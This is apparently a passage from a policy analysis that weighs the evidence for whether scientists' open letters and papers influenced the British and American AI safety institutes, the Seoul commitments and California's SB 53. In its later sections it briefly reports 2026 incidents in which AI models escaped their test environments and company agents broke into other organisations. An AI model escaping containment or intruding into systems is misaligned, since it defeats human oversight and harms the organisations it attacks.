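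The statement is a plausible cause of that change, but there are others. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that policymakers were "in a state of panic" over both the statement and the new chatbots when Sunak announced the summit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The meeting with the three company heads, which also covered existential threats, took place six days before the statement. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak chose to run the taskforce, had already called in the *Financial Times* for a slower race towards "God-like AI".

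Britain would probably have set up a body to test models anyway, since it already had the taskforce and the money. Without the statement and the scientists who advised the taskforce, that body might have paid less attention to extreme risks. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore moderate.

The case that scientists' statements led to the American institute is weak. The White House had been drafting the executive order behind the institute since July, and no known document links it to a scientists' statement. The Daily Beast's openly hostile *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* credits the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, with shaping the order. Britain's example may also have helped. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

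### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments came a day after the *Science* paper. Governments and companies had settled the text of the commitments by then, so the final paper can't have produced it. The preprint, which already called for if-then commitments, appeared seven months earlier, in October 2023, so it had time to have some effect.

But the companies had closer models to copy. Anthropic's policy was public a month before the preprint. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for Bletchley, and on 27 October it issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling", which is much the same idea. Officials could hardly have written the guidance in the three days after the preprint appeared. No official text connects the commitments to the scientists, so the evidence that their statements led to the commitments is weak.

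Bengio's interim report may have helped by giving the ministers at Seoul a common account of the risks. That could explain why governments wanted a promise from the companies, but not why they chose this particular one.

In September 2026 the paper by Chan and colleagues likewise made news one day before the White House Accord. Authors have good reason to publish when people are paying attention, so the close dates are better evidence of good timing than of influence.

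### SB 53, link by link

The chain from the scientists to SB 53 has more links, and some are well documented.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three academics to advise him on what to do instead. That panel would not have existed without SB 1047, so the scientists' campaign mattered even though it failed.

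The next link, from the 2024 paper to the panel, is the weakest. None of the panel's leaders had co-written the paper, and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Dawn Song, a co-author, was one of five senior advisers. Two other co-authors, Bengio and Hadfield, were among 24 people who reviewed the draft, as was Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of extreme-risk claims. More than 60 individuals and organisations then sent comments. Bommasani and colleagues summarised the comments without naming who made them, so outsiders can't tell what Bengio or Hadfield changed.

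Bengio's International AI Safety Report had a clearer influence. Bommasani and colleagues drew on it for their account of AI's abilities and dangers and for the idea of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. The California panel responded by proposing rules that would produce evidence through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports.

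The panel would probably have favoured disclosure anyway. Bommasani had led a Stanford index that grades companies on how much they reveal about their models, and the California report uses its scores throughout. In the 2024 edition, developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

There is strong evidence that the panel influenced SB 53. The law's opening section names the panel and repeats several of its principles almost word for word. Amendments in July 2025, a month after the panel's final report, added the requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports. The whistleblower protections, however, came from SB 1047 and had been in the bill since February, before the panel published even a draft.

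The contents of the three texts point the same way.

| Measure | 2024 paper | California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Mandatory | Recommended | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory | Recommended, with a narrow definition at first | Yes, with a narrow definition |
| Disclosure of safety practices | Detailed commitments, open to scrutiny | Central recommendation | Yes |
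| Registration of models | Mandatory | Not recommended | No |
| Outside auditors | Full access from the start | Favoured, with legal protection for researchers | No |
| Licensing and power to halt | Yes | Not recommended | No |

SB 53 stays within what the California report recommended, and its narrow definition of an incident is the strongest sign that the law drew on that report rather than the 2024 paper. The panel warned that broad criteria could bury serious cases among trivial ones and advised the state to begin with narrow criteria and widen them later. The 2024 paper gives no reason to start narrow. Because the definition is narrow, OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

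Legislators didn't follow the panel on everything. It had concluded that a training-compute threshold shouldn't be used alone, but SB 53 uses one alone to decide which developers it covers. Politics may also explain some of the match between the panel's recommendations and the bill, because a legislature that has just had SB 1047 vetoed will prefer the mildest measures available. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, but had never fully endorsed SB 1047.

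Overall, the evidence that scientists influenced SB 53 is moderate. The evidence that the 2024 paper did so is weak.

### Rival explanations

Scientists had been signing open letters on AI safety since 2015, but no government set up a safety institute until after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Pouget and colleagues point out that 28 countries and the EU already belonged to a partnership on AI, founded in 2018, but that ChatGPT created the urgency for a dedicated effort on advanced systems. Its release explains the timing of governments' action in 2023 better than any statement by scientists does, but it doesn't explain why they set up institutes to test for extreme risks rather than concentrate on jobs or copyright.

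In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors proposed safety standards, registration, reporting and possibly licences for frontier models. Hadfield was a co-author, so the 2024 paper partly restated ideas she had already published. Another co-author, Jade Leung, became the British institute's chief technology officer. The group had proposals ready and people in government, the combination that worked in arms control. Its proposals are the strongest alternative to the scientists' statements as a source of specific measures.

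*Company interests.* Developers had access to ministers and wanted rules they could accept. They kept that access after Sunak left office. According to the New Statesman, Keir Starmer's cabinet agreed on its commitment to AI at a November 2024 meeting where Hassabis was the guest. Measures that companies already practised, such as safety frameworks, generally became law more easily than licensing did. This explanation fits all three outcomes, though it helps more in explaining which recommendations succeeded than who first thought of them.

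The scientists' advice to Washington hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but the reporting duty disappeared after the 2024 election brought in a new president. In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, which is close to what the scientists wanted. More than two years later, the government still had no bill.

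*The events of 2026.* The year's incidents came too late to explain the institutes, the Seoul commitments or SB 53, but they explain much of what followed. Random Lengths News reported that Newsom's November recommendations followed "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments. In 2024 he had rejected a weaker shutdown rule, although Bengio, Hinton and Russell urged him to accept it. The scientists gave much the same advice in 2026, but by then the incidents had occurred.

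Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July 2026, and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were among those who then called for a slowdown. Bengio and Russell had already signed the pause letter of March 2023, but no laboratory paused. By 2026, however, the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations, and the people calling for restraint could stop the work themselves. Anthropic did so in November, but only for a few weeks.

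The calls also reached politicians quickly. Newsom ordered his review of California's AI laws six days after Amodei and Altman made their pledges on 12 September, and the White House Accord followed 11 days after that. Both had other causes, including the attack on Hugging Face, which had been public for two months. But executives who ask for limits on their own companies remove one of the main arguments against those limits, which the scientists could not do.

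### Statements that failed

Counting only the outcomes that match the statements would overstate their influence, because several of the scientists' most specific requests were not taken up. Nobody adopted the one-third share for safety. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and launched his own AI company that summer. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, and with a few weeks left, none was close. The October 2025 call to ban superintelligence has not led to a ban anywhere.

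SB 1047 is the most informative failure because it tested the scientists' influence on a single decision, and some leading researchers supported the bill while others opposed it. Newsom's veto is roughly what Haas would have predicted, because his theory concerns experts who agree with one another. When they disagree, a politician can choose the advice he prefers.

### The evidence graded

| Outcome | Possible cause | Came first? | Distinctive trace? | Would it have happened anyway? | Evidence |
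|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | May 2023 statement and scientific advisers | Yes | Sunak quoted the statement | In some form, perhaps with less focus on extreme risks | Moderate |
| British institute | October 2023 preprint | By two days | None | Yes | Weak |
| American institute | Either statement | Yes, though the preprint by only eight days | None known | Probably | Weak |
| Seoul commitments | Preprint or *Science* paper | The preprint did; the paper came too late | None | Probably | Weak |
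| SB 53 | *Science* paper | Yes | One general citation in the California report | Probably | Weak |
| SB 53 | Scientists' campaign for SB 1047 and work on official reports | Yes | The veto led to the panel; the panel's wording is in the law | Perhaps not | Moderate |

None of the evidence here that the statements caused the uptake is rated "strong". That rating would require something like a drafter's account of using the paper, or a distinctive provision that appeared in the paper first.

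### Influence that leaves no trace

A defender of the statements could object that these tests measure the wrong thing, because an open letter may work by making a subject respectable. Before May 2023, a minister who talked about human extinction from AI risked looking foolish, but afterwards the minister could point to hundreds of experts. An official who felt freer to propose a testing institute as a result would not cite the statement or copy its wording, and might not even remember it.

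The objection has some support. Seven months after a British white paper called existential risks unlikely, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech about losing control of AI. He said he didn't want to be alarmist, and he seems to have relied on the statement to justify raising the subject at all. If that is right, the statement did more to bring about the British institute than "moderate" suggests.

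ChatGPT was spreading and GPT-4 came out in the same months as the letter, and either could have made extreme risk an ordinary subject for ministers without it. The change was also easy to reverse. In February 2025 JD Vance told a summit that he hadn't come to talk about safety, although the statement still had its signatories. The argument that the scientists' statements caused the change is weakest for the 2024 paper, because ministers were already discussing extreme risk when it came out.

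Researchers could get better evidence by comparing parliamentary debates before and after 30 May 2023 in countries where the press covered ChatGPT equally but gave the statement different amounts of coverage. They could also ask the officials who planned the Bletchley summit whether anyone had proposed a summit before the statement appeared.
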